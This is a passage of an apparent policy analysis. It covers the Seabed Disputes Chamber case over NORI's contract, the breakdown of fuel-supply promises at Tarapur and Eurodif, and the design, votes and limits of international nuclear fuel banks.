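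In April NORI asked what procedure the Commission would follow and on what legal basis it was asking the questions. The Commission's chair replied that it was not in session and that she could not speak for it on her own. The deadline for NORI's answers remained 31 May.

### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

On 5 June 2026 NORI and TOML sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of ITLOS judges that hears cases about the international seabed. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases. The companies asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until it had ruled on whether the Authority had treated them fairly.

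NORI nearly lost its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July, because of its own caution. At the end of June its lawyers asked the Chamber's president to tell both sides not to do anything that would undermine a future order, and he did. NORI had wanted to freeze only the inquiry, but the Authority interpreted the president's instruction so broadly that it stopped considering NORI's application to extend the contract. The Commission eventually resumed work on the extension, reasoning that its recommendation would not be binding and that letting the contract expire would probably cause another dispute.

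On 18 July the Chamber unanimously refused to suspend the inquiry but ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the extension. The Authority had to explain its procedures and questions to NORI and give the company a reasonable time to answer. The Chamber issued a similar order for TOML.

The Authority had argued that the judges had no jurisdiction because the Convention does not let them review how the Authority uses its discretion. The Chamber answered that due process was a separate matter. The judges would not replace the Commission's judgement with their own on whether sharing survey data with a sister company broke the contract, but they could intervene if the Commission decided that it did without telling NORI what it was accused of.

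The Authority also argued that the companies could lose only money, which it could repay later. The Chamber disagreed, because a company that loses its chance to influence a decision usually cannot get it back. NORI had its order in six weeks, whereas the steelmaker Meroni had waited well over a year for its judgment against the High Authority. NORI's order is only provisional, and the judges have yet to decide whether the Authority treated NORI unfairly.

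Antsygina (2026) argues in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the companies won the first stage of the dispute, because they established that contractors can take the Authority to court over its procedures. Greenpeace Canada (2026) emphasised that the inquiry would continue. Both are right. Under the order, the Authority will take longer to punish a contractor, but a finding against NORI reached through a fair procedure would also be harder to attack.

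### A contract and an application for the same seabed

Later that month the Council extended NORI's contract until July 2031. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace, quoted by Mongabay, called this a "dangerous precedent" because a sister company was seeking to mine the same areas under American law.

Antsygina explains that the inquiry had not found any violation, so the Council could approve the extension on the Commission's recommendation. The Council also had a practical reason to approve it, because if NORI's contract had lapsed, TMC USA could still have gone ahead with its American application and the Authority would have lost much of its hold over the company. While the contract lasts, the Authority can demand information and can suspend or terminate the contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations. But the extension also lets the company keep its contract with the Authority while it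 waits for a better offer from Washington.

| | Through the Authority | Through NOAA |
|---|---|---|
| Company | NORI and TOML | TMC USA |
| Exploration rights | NORI until July 2031; TOML until 11 January 2027 | Applications pending |
| Right to mine commercially | None yet | None yet |
| Who decides on mining | The Council, on the Commission's advice | NOAA's Administrator |
| Mining rules | Unfinished | In force, revised in January 2026 |
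| Who must respect the rights | The Authority's members | Americans, and any states that agree to |

The Council has been drafting the Authority's rules since 2014, and its members had hoped to finish by the end of 2026. At the July meeting they still disagreed about how to share the revenue and whether the rules should cover only nodules or also the minerals on underwater mountains and around hot vents. They decided against an extra meeting in October, so talks will resume in March 2027.

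### The case for leaving and the case against

The Metals Company (2026) argues that investors put large sums into exploration because they expected transparent, predictable and fairly applied rules. Its complaint about delay is reasonable. The 1994 Agreement gave Nauru a right to rules within two years of requesting them, and five years after its request there are none. But the Agreement also gave NORI a way to proceed without them, which NORI never tested by applying to mine. The company could answer that no bank would lend against a provisional approval that opponents were certain to challenge.

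Washington argues that a treaty does not bind a country that has not joined it, so NOAA relies on the 1980 act. The White House's 2025 executive order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, presents the policy as a matter of national security, on the grounds that the country needs minerals that foreign adversaries do not control.

This defence works better for the United States than for The Metals Company. NORI and TOML signed contracts with the Authority and promised to obey its rules. If they helped a sister company mine the same seabed without the Authority's permission, they could have broken those promises even if the American permit was valid under American law. Judge Kittichaisaree wrote in a declaration attached to the order that the Chamber might later consider whether NORI had misused its separate legal personality to evade the treaty.

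Opponents consider American permits an attempt to take something that belongs to everyone. China, which has exploration contracts of its own, said in April 2025 that the executive order violated international law. Campaigners also object that mining could cause irreversible damage to a part of the ocean that scientists barely know. Supporters reply that it would do less damage than mines on land. The legal and environmental disputes are separate, since a government could support seabed mining and still object to American permits, or oppose mining even if the Authority approved it.

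The strongest argument that the common heritage principle binds the United States is that it has become customary law, which applies even to countries that have not joined the treaty. The United States voted for the principle in 1970, which supports this argument. But it has maintained since 1980 that its companies may mine the deep seabed, and governments have never had to decide the question for a working mine.

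Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, asks which pollution rules an outsider has to follow, leaving aside who owns the nodules. He argues that customary law requires the United States to prevent serious harm, take proper care and assess the environmental effects before it permits mining. Mining vehicles stir up sediment that can drift beyond the area the United States has licensed. He calls it "referential arbitrage" when a state leaves the body that sets a standard but remains bound by the standard.

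On Mathlouthi's argument, the deadlock also makes it harder to judge whether an outsider is taking proper care. A mining code could have served as evidence of what that care requires. Without one, he finds the benchmark weaker, though it still exists. He suggests that the Council ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion, which it could do without American consent.

### Deadlock or absence?

There is good evidence that the deadlock drove The Metals Company away from the Authority. The company tried the Authority first, used the two-year rule to try to force a decision, and changed course only after the Council had missed one deadline and was about to miss another. If the Council had adopted workable rules in 2023, the company would probably have applied to the Authority, since nearly every other country would then have recognised its right to mine.

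But the same deadlock held up every other contractor, and the Authority's inquiry singled out only the two that belong to The Metals Company. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because many of the others are state bodies or companies with close ties to their governments, and are unlikely to ask Washington for a permit. It does show that a contractor needs another source of a licence to bypass the Authority. Any member of the Authority would have broken the Convention by offering The Metals Company a licence, but the United States is not a member.

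American absence from the Law of the Sea Convention does not fully explain the timing either. The 1980 act had been available for 45 years, and Lockheed Martin had not opened a mine under its licences. By 2025 manufacturers wanted more battery metals, the US government was worried about Chinese control of them, and the president was willing to use the old law. The deadlock at the International Seabed Authority gave The Metals Company a reason to leave and an argument to defend its decision, while the American law gave it another way to seek a permit.

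Membership of the Authority might not have stopped the United States from issuing permits. France was a member of Euratom when it told its companies to ignore the fuel monopoly, and a member of the Authority can leave the Convention on a year's notice. But the European Commission could take France to court and win. If the United States were a party, other members could bring a case against it in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and an administration that wanted to issue permits would have to leave the treaty first or openly break it. As things are, the Authority can only put pressure on its own contractors and members.

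That pressure may still matter because the Convention forbids its members to recognise rights to minerals taken from the international seabed outside its rules. Allseas, The Metals Company's offshore partner, is based in Switzerland, and Pamco, a Japanese smelter, has processed a trial batch of the company's nodules. Switzerland and Japan belong to the Authority. If they enforced the ban on their own companies, TMC USA would need another ship operator and another smelter, even with an American permit.

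## Broken fuel supply promises: Tarapur and Eurodif

The Metals Company wanted a mining right that a bank would trust for decades. A government that builds a reactor to run on imported fuel needs similar confidence in its supplier, because the reactor may run for thirty years and a foreign government has to approve the deliveries. India and Iran both say that a Western supplier let them down. India's complaint is about American fuel for its power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and Iran's is about Eurodif, an enrichment company in France that it had helped to finance.

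### What makes a supply promise credible

A buyer can trust a supply promise if everyone able to stop a delivery would lose more by stopping it than by allowing it. The buyer therefore has to know who those people are, whose law they follow and what they would lose by refusing.

After diplomats sign a fuel agreement, other parts of the supplier's government can usually still stop the fuel. A regulator may have to license each shipment, and a legislature may be able to overrule the regulator. If the supplier's law governs exports, the legislature can also add conditions after the buyer has built its reactor.

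A supplier often loses little by refusing to deliver fuel. Suppose a year's fuel costs $30 million, and the buyer would otherwise have to spend $300 million on other electricity. A supplier that refuses loses a $30 million sale and may find another customer, while the buyer is $270 million worse off. The promise would be stronger if the supplier had left $300 million with a neutral bank, to be paid to the buyer after a refusal. India had no such deposit, and Iran had in effect deposited its own money with its supplier.

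### Tarapur's only supplier

India first planned to fuel Tarapur with natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. In the 1963 hearings printed in the U.S. Congress' *International Agreements for Cooperation*, a State Department witness recalled that an American manufacturer had asked India to consider enriched-uranium designs too. India agreed as a courtesy, and the two lowest bids were American. The United States approved a loan of up to $80 million.

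In August 1963 the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed for thirty years, and India agreed to use nobody else's there. India accepted inspections and promised not to use the fuel for weapons or any other military purpose. It could separate plutonium from the spent fuel, known as reprocessing, only if both governments agreed that safeguards would still work.

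India owned and held the fuel already delivered, but Washington controlled further deliveries. The exclusivity clause made India more vulnerable, because buying from anyone else would have broken the agreement.

### A test in 1974 and a new law in 1978

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and some of the heavy water that let the reactor run on natural uranium most likely came from the United States. American officials had warned India in 1970 not to use American materials in any explosive. After the test, India explicitly committed to using American fuel at Tarapur only for the power station.

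Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A country without nuclear weapons could now buy American nuclear fuel only if it accepted international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. India allowed inspectors into Tarapur but not into several plants of its own design. It said it would open those when every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same.

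The Act allowed a grace period, and India applied for two shipments during it, in September 1978 and August 1979. The U.S. Senate's hearing record, *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), shows that officials disagreed about what the grace period covered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed exports, thought the fuel had to leave by 10 March 1980. State Department lawyers thought it was enough that India had applied before 10 September 1979 and had not tried to evade the law. They also blamed the delay entirely on the American government. On the Commission's reading, American agencies could bring the ban into force against India just by working slowly.

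| Date in 1980 | Who decided | Decision on the two shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Could not license them |
| 19 June | President Carter | Authorised them |
| 18 September | House of Representatives | Voted 298 to 98 to block them |
| 24 September | Senate | Voted 48 to 46 to let them go |

Both chambers of Congress had to vote against the shipments to block them, so the result would have been different if two senators had changed sides. Carter telephoned several senators from Air Force One, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the votes.

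A refusal would have carried serious risks for Carter. India had repeatedly said that it would honour the agreement only as long as the fuel came. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) warned that India might claim that the United States had broken the agreement and then reprocess the fuel it already had. The State Department feared that India might also end inspections at Tarapur, which no country had done before, and accept a Soviet offer to supply fuel.

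These consequences fell mainly on the people who ran foreign policy. A member of the House could vote against the shipment to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons without having to negotiate with India afterwards. By October 1982 only one of the two shipments had arrived.

### Which side broke the agreement?

The American case starts with India's nuclear test. India had used foreign help, given for peaceful purposes, to make the explosive, and it would not rule out making more. Senator John Glenn, who had worked on the Act, argued that if the United States made an exception for India, it would be extremely difficult to refuse anyone else.

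Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that India was using the spent fuel at Tarapur, which contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, as a "hostage", and he called this blackmail. He said India would claim the right to do what it liked with the plutonium if the Americans stopped fuel deliveries, and would claim the same right when the agreement ended in 1993 if they continued.

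The Americans also had a legal argument. In the 1966 sales contract, India had agreed to comply with American law on the supply of nuclear material, including later changes to it. Two members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, argued that India had therefore accepted the 1978 Act in advance.

India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the lower house of parliament in April 1981 that the fuel supply agreement with the United States had the force of a treaty, so a later domestic law could not change it (the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981)). He added that some delays had been so long that they almost amounted to default.

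India's 1974 nuclear test was a good reason to distrust the country, but it did not break the Tarapur agreement. The 1963 agreement let the United States suspend cooperation if India violated its guarantees about Tarapur. In 1980 the State Department told the Senate that, as far as it knew, India had kept those guarantees.

The sales contract helps the American side more, because the 1963 agreement left the terms of sale to a later contract. But if Gilinsky and Bradford were right, Congress could have cancelled the thirty-year promise at any time by changing the law, without putting the United States in breach. The promise would then have given India very little assurance.

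### France takes over, then stops

In April 1981 American officials suggested an "amicable termination" of the agreement, but India preferred to keep it and get the fuel. The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India agree to end row over A-fuel supply* reported that President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed to a compromise in July 1982, and that France agreed to consider supplying the fuel instead. The 1978 Act did not apply to French companies.

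France then made it a condition that safeguards on the fuel continue after 1993, as the United States also wanted. Rao told the upper house in October that India would rather lose the French fuel than accept this, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). India and the United States amended their agreement on 30 November, and the first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

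France may have had something to lose by refusing, since a supplier that wants to sell aircraft has a reason to keep a promise about fuel. *Indo-French Ties*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, discussed the fuel alongside India's purchase of French aircraft and doubted that France would have dropped its objections unless it had "other considerations". The editorial offered no proof of a bargain.

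Some American critics thought the new arrangement still left Washington in charge. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that India was already breaking the agreement by claiming that it could use the plutonium freely after 1993, and that the United States could therefore suspend deliveries "through France, its delegee". India had changed suppliers partly to get away from American law, but under this argument the French fuel was still subject to American rights.

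France supplied Tarapur for about ten years, then announced that it would stop when the arrangement ended in October 1993, although it might continue if India signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Down To Earth, *France stops supply of uranium*, 1993). Much like the American law, the treaty would have required India to open all its facilities to inspection. India refused to sign, and later bought fuel for Tarapur from China and Russia.

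### Iran's ten percent of Eurodif

Unlike India, Iran had a claim as a part-owner of its supplier. Eurodif, founded in 1973, ran one enrichment plant in France for several countries. The partners helped pay for the plant and bought its enriched uranium, but only France had access to the technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that this design was appealing because it made it hard for partners to divert uranium or learn how to enrich it, and in theory gave them strong assurance of supply.

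Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share of Eurodif was 10 percent. France held the rest of Sofidif and another 28 percent of Eurodif directly, according to a 1977 report described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. If votes followed shares and Sofidif voted as its French majority wished, France controlled 53 percent of the votes in Eurodif. Without Sofidif it would have had only 28 percent, so Iran's investment may have helped France outvote the other partners.

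In 1974 the Shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the plant's output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Islamic revolution.

Iran's new government cancelled the Eurodif agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. It also cancelled two French reactors, whose parts France used in one of its own power stations, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. Iran wanted its loan back with interest. French companies wanted compensation for the contracts Iran had broken, and went to court to seize the loan repayments before Iran received them. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) is the published report of a 1989 ruling in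 that dispute.

France repaid the loan slowly, and had returned $330 million by May 1987, when Iran's parliament approved arbitration of the dispute (MEES, *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*, 1987). MEES's *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan* (1987) reported that a French spokesman hinted at a second instalment that December, soon after the two governments had apparently agreed to release each other's embassy staff. Repayment seems to have depended at least partly on diplomacy.

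The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, and the French companies received compensation, partly from an export insurer. By then Iran wanted nuclear fuel again and asked for uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any, although Iran was still a shareholder.

The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran could still receive dividends through Sofidif, but France blocked them in 2007 to enforce United Nations sanctions. Iran's share had never given it custody of any uranium or a say in who received it.

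Iran's complaint is weaker than India's, because Iran broke the contract first. For most of the 1980s it did not want the fuel, and in 1991 it accepted a settlement which, on the French account, left it with no right to the fuel. Its argument about ownership is harder to answer. Eurodif operated under French law alone, whereas Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands share, operates under an international agreement. When France refused to deliver, Iran had no partner with the power to overrule it, and France lost little more than a sale.

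### Would they have made their own fuel anyway?

Iran has used the Eurodif case to argue that it cannot rely on foreigners and must control every stage of fuel production. It made this argument when Russia offered it a share in a joint enrichment plant, for example. Indian politicians drew a similar lesson from Tarapur. In 1982 Piloo Mody, an opposition member of the upper house, called the government's hopes for the 1963 agreement "somewhat childish" and told it to arrange for fuel at home. By 1993 the station's engineers had a plan to replace enriched uranium with plutonium from spent fuel, which they thought would keep the reactors running until 2010.

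India's distrust outlasted the dispute. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objected that the newer U.S.-India nuclear agreement again let Washington end cooperation unilaterally, with only political assurances that it would do so only in exceptional circumstances. A large fuel stockpile would protect India better than assurances, but in a 2006 law the U.S. Congress said that any fuel reserve for India should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", which would limit how long India could withstand a cut-off.

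Sceptics reply that both governments wanted these technologies before their suppliers broke any promises. India was already planning its own reprocessing plants in 1963, when American officials were still promising thirty years of fuel. Rowen argued that India had claimed the right to make nuclear explosives since the 1950s, and that Americans had fooled themselves into expecting it to give up that claim. Iran secretly revived weapons-related work in the mid-1980s, several years before France refused to deliver, and later obtained enrichment centrifuge designs from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network.

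The sceptics are probably right about how both programmes began. The American cut-off may still have made India work harder on plutonium fuel for Tarapur, but India did not become self-sufficient and went on importing enriched uranium for the station. The French refusal came too late to explain why Iran restarted its nuclear work, though it may have strengthened the Iranians who wanted to enrich uranium at home.

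Broken promises also make a government's motives harder to judge. A government that wants a bomb and one that only wants reliable electricity can both cite Tarapur when asking for an enrichment plant. Governments later designed fuel banks partly to stop those seeking a bomb from using this argument, while ensuring that those seeking electricity still had fuel.

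## Reserves of last resort: nuclear fuel banks and the objections of non-aligned states

A fuel bank sells low-enriched uranium to a country whose usual supplier has cut it off for political reasons. The buyer pays the market price, so the benefit is insurance. A government that trusts this insurance has less reason to build an enrichment plant, and its neighbours have less reason to worry about what the plant might later make. After Tarapur and Eurodif, a supplier's promise alone was unlikely to have this effect.

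The idea of an international nuclear fuel bank is older than the IAEA. President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that governments should give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would store it, protect it and allocate it for peaceful uses. The IAEA opened in 1957 but became better known for its inspections. In 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach to enrichment that would guarantee fuel without adding more plants. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances until 2012, counts about twelve proposals over the next four years.

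### Ninety tonnes in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's own bank grew out of a proposal by a private group, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In September 2006 NTI offered $50 million, donated by the investor Warren Buffett, if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge completed the sum in March 2009.

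Kazakhstan was the only country that offered to host the bank. The IAEA hoped to open it by the end of 2014, but the two sides spent nearly three and a half years negotiating the host agreement. Rauf blames this on both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. The uranium arrived in 2019, with 32 cylinders from the French company Orano in October and 28 from Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom in December.

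The 60 cylinders hold 90 tonnes, enough for the first core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor or for three later refuellings. The world's reactors need more than 380 refuellings a year, so the bank holds less than 1 percent of annual demand. With yearly refuelling, the stock would last a country with one reactor about three years and a country with four about nine months. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* quotes an American official as saying that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out".

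Unlike Euratom, the IAEA paid for the uranium it owns and can sell it. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, stores the uranium. Kazakhstan charges one euro a year for the storage facility and pays for its electricity, heating and staff. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, donors initially pledged $150 million to cover the set-up and estimated running costs until 2036.

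The host agreement, which Kazakhstan published with its ratification law, took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews automatically for another ten unless either side has given a year's notice. Kazakhstan can therefore lawfully end the arrangement once a decade, and the IAEA would then have to pay to move the uranium. If the IAEA left because Kazakhstan had broken the agreement, Kazakhstan would pay.

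The countries that sold the uranium could have been a bigger problem for the bank than its host. Governments often attach conditions, known as "flags", to nuclear exports. One common flag requires the buyer to get the exporter's consent before passing the material on. Some supplier states wanted the IAEA to accept this condition for the bank. The IAEA's staff refused, because a supplier could then have blocked a delivery to a country it had cut off.

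The model contract for buyers still subjects the uranium to any conditions the IAEA must impose to meet its obligations to the countries of origin. IAEA staff wrote in 2012 that they would interpret any such conditions in line with the IAEA's own statute and criteria, which would rule out a national veto. But this was an internal note, and a supplier government might interpret its rights more broadly.

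### From cut-off to delivery

Suppose a country with one reactor quarrels with the government that supplies its enriched uranium, and the shipments stop. The reactor needs new fuel in a year.

A country can draw on the bank only if "exceptional circumstances" have disrupted supply to a power station and the country cannot get uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. This could be hard to prove, because enrichment plants in several countries compete for customers, and a single willing seller would normally rule out the application.

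The country then applies to the Director General, who checks the other criteria. It must accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material there, and the Board of Governors must have no open safeguards issue with it. The Board set these conditions in advance and does not vote on the request, although the Director General keeps it informed.

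The country then signs a contract and pays the cost of replacing the uranium, which may be much more than the IAEA paid in 2019. It may use the uranium only in the power station that lost its supply, and may not enrich it further or re-export it without the IAEA's agreement. The IAEA must also agree to where and how the country stores or reprocesses the spent fuel, including any plutonium in it. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any country's own export controls, so a country would accept them only if it had no other supplier.

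Kazakhstan must receive a list of the goods at least 90 days before an export and details of the route at least 30 days before. The customer country takes ownership at the Ulba plant and becomes responsible for the journey. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the cylinders travel by rail across Russia to St Petersburg or across China to a port. The 2015 transit agreement with Russia bars any interference with the IAEA's uranium or tax on it. A customer that Russia had cut off would probably still prefer the Chinese route.

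Orano's shipment took more than four weeks to reach Oskemen from France. If a shipment out of Oskemen takes as long, and the 90 days' notice starts when the country signs, the uranium would arrive about four months after signing. Starting the paperwork early could shorten this.

A country that receives enriched uranium from a fuel bank still needs a factory to turn it into pellets and seal them in metal rods, in bundles that fit its particular reactor. Only a few companies can do this, and as Trend reported in 2010, neither the IAEA's bank nor the Russian reserve guarantees that one of them will agree to. If the government that cut off the country's enriched uranium also controls the company that makes its fuel bundles, the country may own several tonnes of uranium that it cannot use. Companies can learn to make fuel for another manufacturer's reactors, but the design and testing take years.

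### Russia, the United States and Britain

The Russian reserve was ready much sooner than the IAEA's bank. The Board approved it in November 2009, and a year later Russia had 120 tonnes of uranium in store at Angarsk in Siberia (World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010)). Russia already had the site and the uranium, but the IAEA had to find a host, write the legal agreements and buy the uranium, so its bank took nine years from approval to its last delivery.

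Russia also pays for the storage and safeguards. The IAEA valued the stock at about $250 million in 2010. If the Director General approves a request, Russia sends the uranium to St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and immediately on to the customer. The customer pays the IAEA in advance, and the IAEA then pays Russia, which puts the money towards refilling the reserve.

The American Assured Fuel Supply, open since August 2011, holds about 230 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the US government made by diluting surplus weapons uranium. The US government decides who can buy it, and foreign customers would still be subject to American export law, which had earlier stopped fuel supplies to India's Tarapur plant.

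Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, in force since March 2011, relies on a government promise instead of a stockpile. The supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement supporting an existing commercial enrichment contract, and the supplier's government promises not to interrupt the contract for political reasons. Britain stressed in its proposal, published by the IAEA, that the scheme would cost the parties little or nothing. This is also its weakness, because a government that broke the agreement would forfeit no uranium or deposit.

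| Scheme | Stock | Title | Custody | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | 90 tonnes | IAEA | Kazakh operator | IAEA Director General |
| Angarsk reserve | 120 tonnes | Russia, until St Petersburg | Russia | IAEA Director General |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes | United States | United States | US government |
| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | None | Set by the commercial contract | Enrichment company | No release; the supplier's government promises not to interfere |

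A country is unlikely to rely on a reserve held by a government that has cut it off, whether that is Russia's reserve at Angarsk or the American stock. Having several reserves in rival hands helps, at least if the country has quarrelled with only one supplier.

Nobody seems to have used any of these schemes. The Ulba plant said it had received no requests since the IAEA bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, and the other schemes have no publicly known customers. The IAEA designed its bank for rare use, and the bank may be useful to states even if they never draw on it. But without any requests, nobody has tested the transit agreements with a real customer or learned how the Director General would judge a borderline case.

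### An inalienable right

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, rests on a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs for the time being and promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. In return for the other countries' promises, Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and promises them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

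Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but the treaty never mentions enrichment. Many developing countries argue that the right must include it, since most power reactors need enriched fuel. The United States has generally answered that the treaty gives no specific right to enrich. Both sides agree that a country loses the protection of Article IV if it uses its programme to seek a bomb, but inspectors can't easily tell how a country intends to use an enrichment plant in ten years' time.

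Most of the resistance to the fuel bank plans came from leading members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. They feared that the banks would make them permanent customers of the few countries that sell enrichment commercially. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had already divided the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. A bargain in which newcomers gave up enrichment in return for guaranteed fuel would add a second division, between countries that enrich uranium and countries that don't. Countries with uranium would export it raw and buy it back enriched.

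Several governments objected when IAEA staff described enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive" technologies, saying that nobody should discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged" sensitivity. The staff pointed out that the Board had itself used the term in earlier decisions about technical aid. Corey Hinderstein of NTI told Horner that the argument had lost touch with reality. She said that building an enrichment plant does not show bad intentions, but that a later government could misuse it and each new owner is another possible source of leaks. Lilienthal's consultants had made much the same argument about governments that change their minds.

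A quarrel over a word could matter because a fuel bank may weaken the right to enrich uranium while leaving it formally intact. Without a reserve, a country that builds an enrichment plant can say that it doesn't trust its suppliers. Once a reserve exists, its neighbours can ask why it needs the plant, and it looks suspicious if it goes ahead. Many supporters of the bank wanted this. This suspicion is a weaker form of the warning that the 1946 plan was meant to give by making any national plant a violation. The objectors probably understood this effect and didn't want it.

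The non-aligned states' third complaint, that suppliers would stay in control, was partly justified. No country has a veto over the IAEA's own bank, but Russia and the United States hold larger reserves, and a Russian plant enriched part of the IAEA's stock in Kazakhstan. The IAEA Board can also block an applicant by keeping a safeguards issue open. But a country that uses none of these reserves depends on suppliers even more.

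### Two votes

The 35-member Board of Governors usually decides by consensus. In June 2009 it considered the Russian and NTI plans and approved neither. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that India led the opposition. In November Russia asked for a vote on its reserve and won it, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The NTI plan came up a year later.

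| | Angarsk reserve, 27 November 2009 | IAEA bank, 3 December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 23 | 28 |
| Against | 8: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Venezuela | None |
| Abstained | 3: India, Kenya, Turkey | 6: Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia, Venezuela |
| Absent | Azerbaijan | Pakistan |

Horner quotes a European diplomat who attributed the gains in support to heavy American lobbying and a friendlier membership, since the Board's seats rotate. The votes especially support the second explanation. None of the eight countries that had opposed the Russian reserve voted for the IAEA's bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. The gains came from nine new members, from Azerbaijan, which had missed the first vote, and from India and Kenya.

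Some of the most determined objectors were unlikely to become customers. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had enrichment plants, and South Africa had once run one and used it to make bombs. These states cared less about a guaranteed supply than about who would count as a legitimate producer. India's change of mind fits this reading. In explaining its vote for the bank, India said it wanted to take part in such schemes "as a supplier state". It could not have been a customer, because it still kept some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors.

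Ecuador, Tunisia and Venezuela had no power reactors and no enrichment programmes to protect. They may have abstained out of solidarity or to keep their options open, and the vote can't show which.

### What the concession cost

In early versions of the idea, some supporters wanted customers to give up enrichment in return for guaranteed fuel. The plan that the Board approved in 2010 instead protects each country's right to establish or expand its own fuel production. Under the plan, eligibility "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle, so a country can build an enrichment plant and still qualify for the bank.

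A simple calculation suggests that the bank had little power to dissuade countries from enriching their own uranium anyway, so this matters less than it seems to. Suppose a country with one reactor would lose $270 million from a year without fuel, because it would have to buy more expensive electricity. Suppose also that enriching its own uranium would cost $50 million a year more than buying fuel abroad. If the government sees a 2 percent chance each year of losing a year's fuel, its expected loss is $5.4 million a year, far less than the extra $50 million, so an enrichment plant would be a bad investment with or without the bank.

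If the government puts the chance of a cut-off at 20 percent, the expected loss is $54 million and the plant is just worth building. A bank that the government expected to deliver only half the time would reduce the loss to $27 million, and the plant would no longer be worth building. These figures are invented, but they show that a bank can change a decision without being fully trusted, and that it matters only to governments that think a cut-off is quite likely.

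Most such governments have bad relations with several suppliers, often because of their nuclear activities, and the safeguards conditions exclude many of them. Iran was ineligible from the start. Its IAEA delegate, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the bank "a new problem", according to *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*, an Associated Press report carried by Fox News. The Iran Times reported that its foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said Iran would accept a fuel bank if it had a branch in Iran. The bank could therefore have helped neither India nor Iran, the two countries whose complaints about suppliers had most strengthened the case for one. Relaxing the conditions would have been worse, since the IAEA could then have sent uranium to a country it suspected of diverting nuclear material.

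Requiring customers to renounce enrichment would probably not have helped, because countries determined to enrich would have declined the offer and those with no such plans would have resented the demand. The reserve was also too small to justify a permanent promise. The United Arab Emirates did give up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but it gained access to American nuclear trade in return, and the Board had not yet approved the bank.

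The bank's remaining use is to weaken one argument for enrichment, and the concession reduced this effect too. A government with an honest record can no longer say that it would have no other source of fuel if its suppliers refused, but it can point out that the Board has confirmed its right to build an enrichment plant.

### A shared plant instead of a shared reserve

A consortium, in which several countries own one enrichment plant, would address the complaint about permanent customers more directly, because the customers would also be owners. In 2005 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, offered foreign companies a share in Iran's enrichment programme, and Russia offered Iran a share in a plant on Russian soil.

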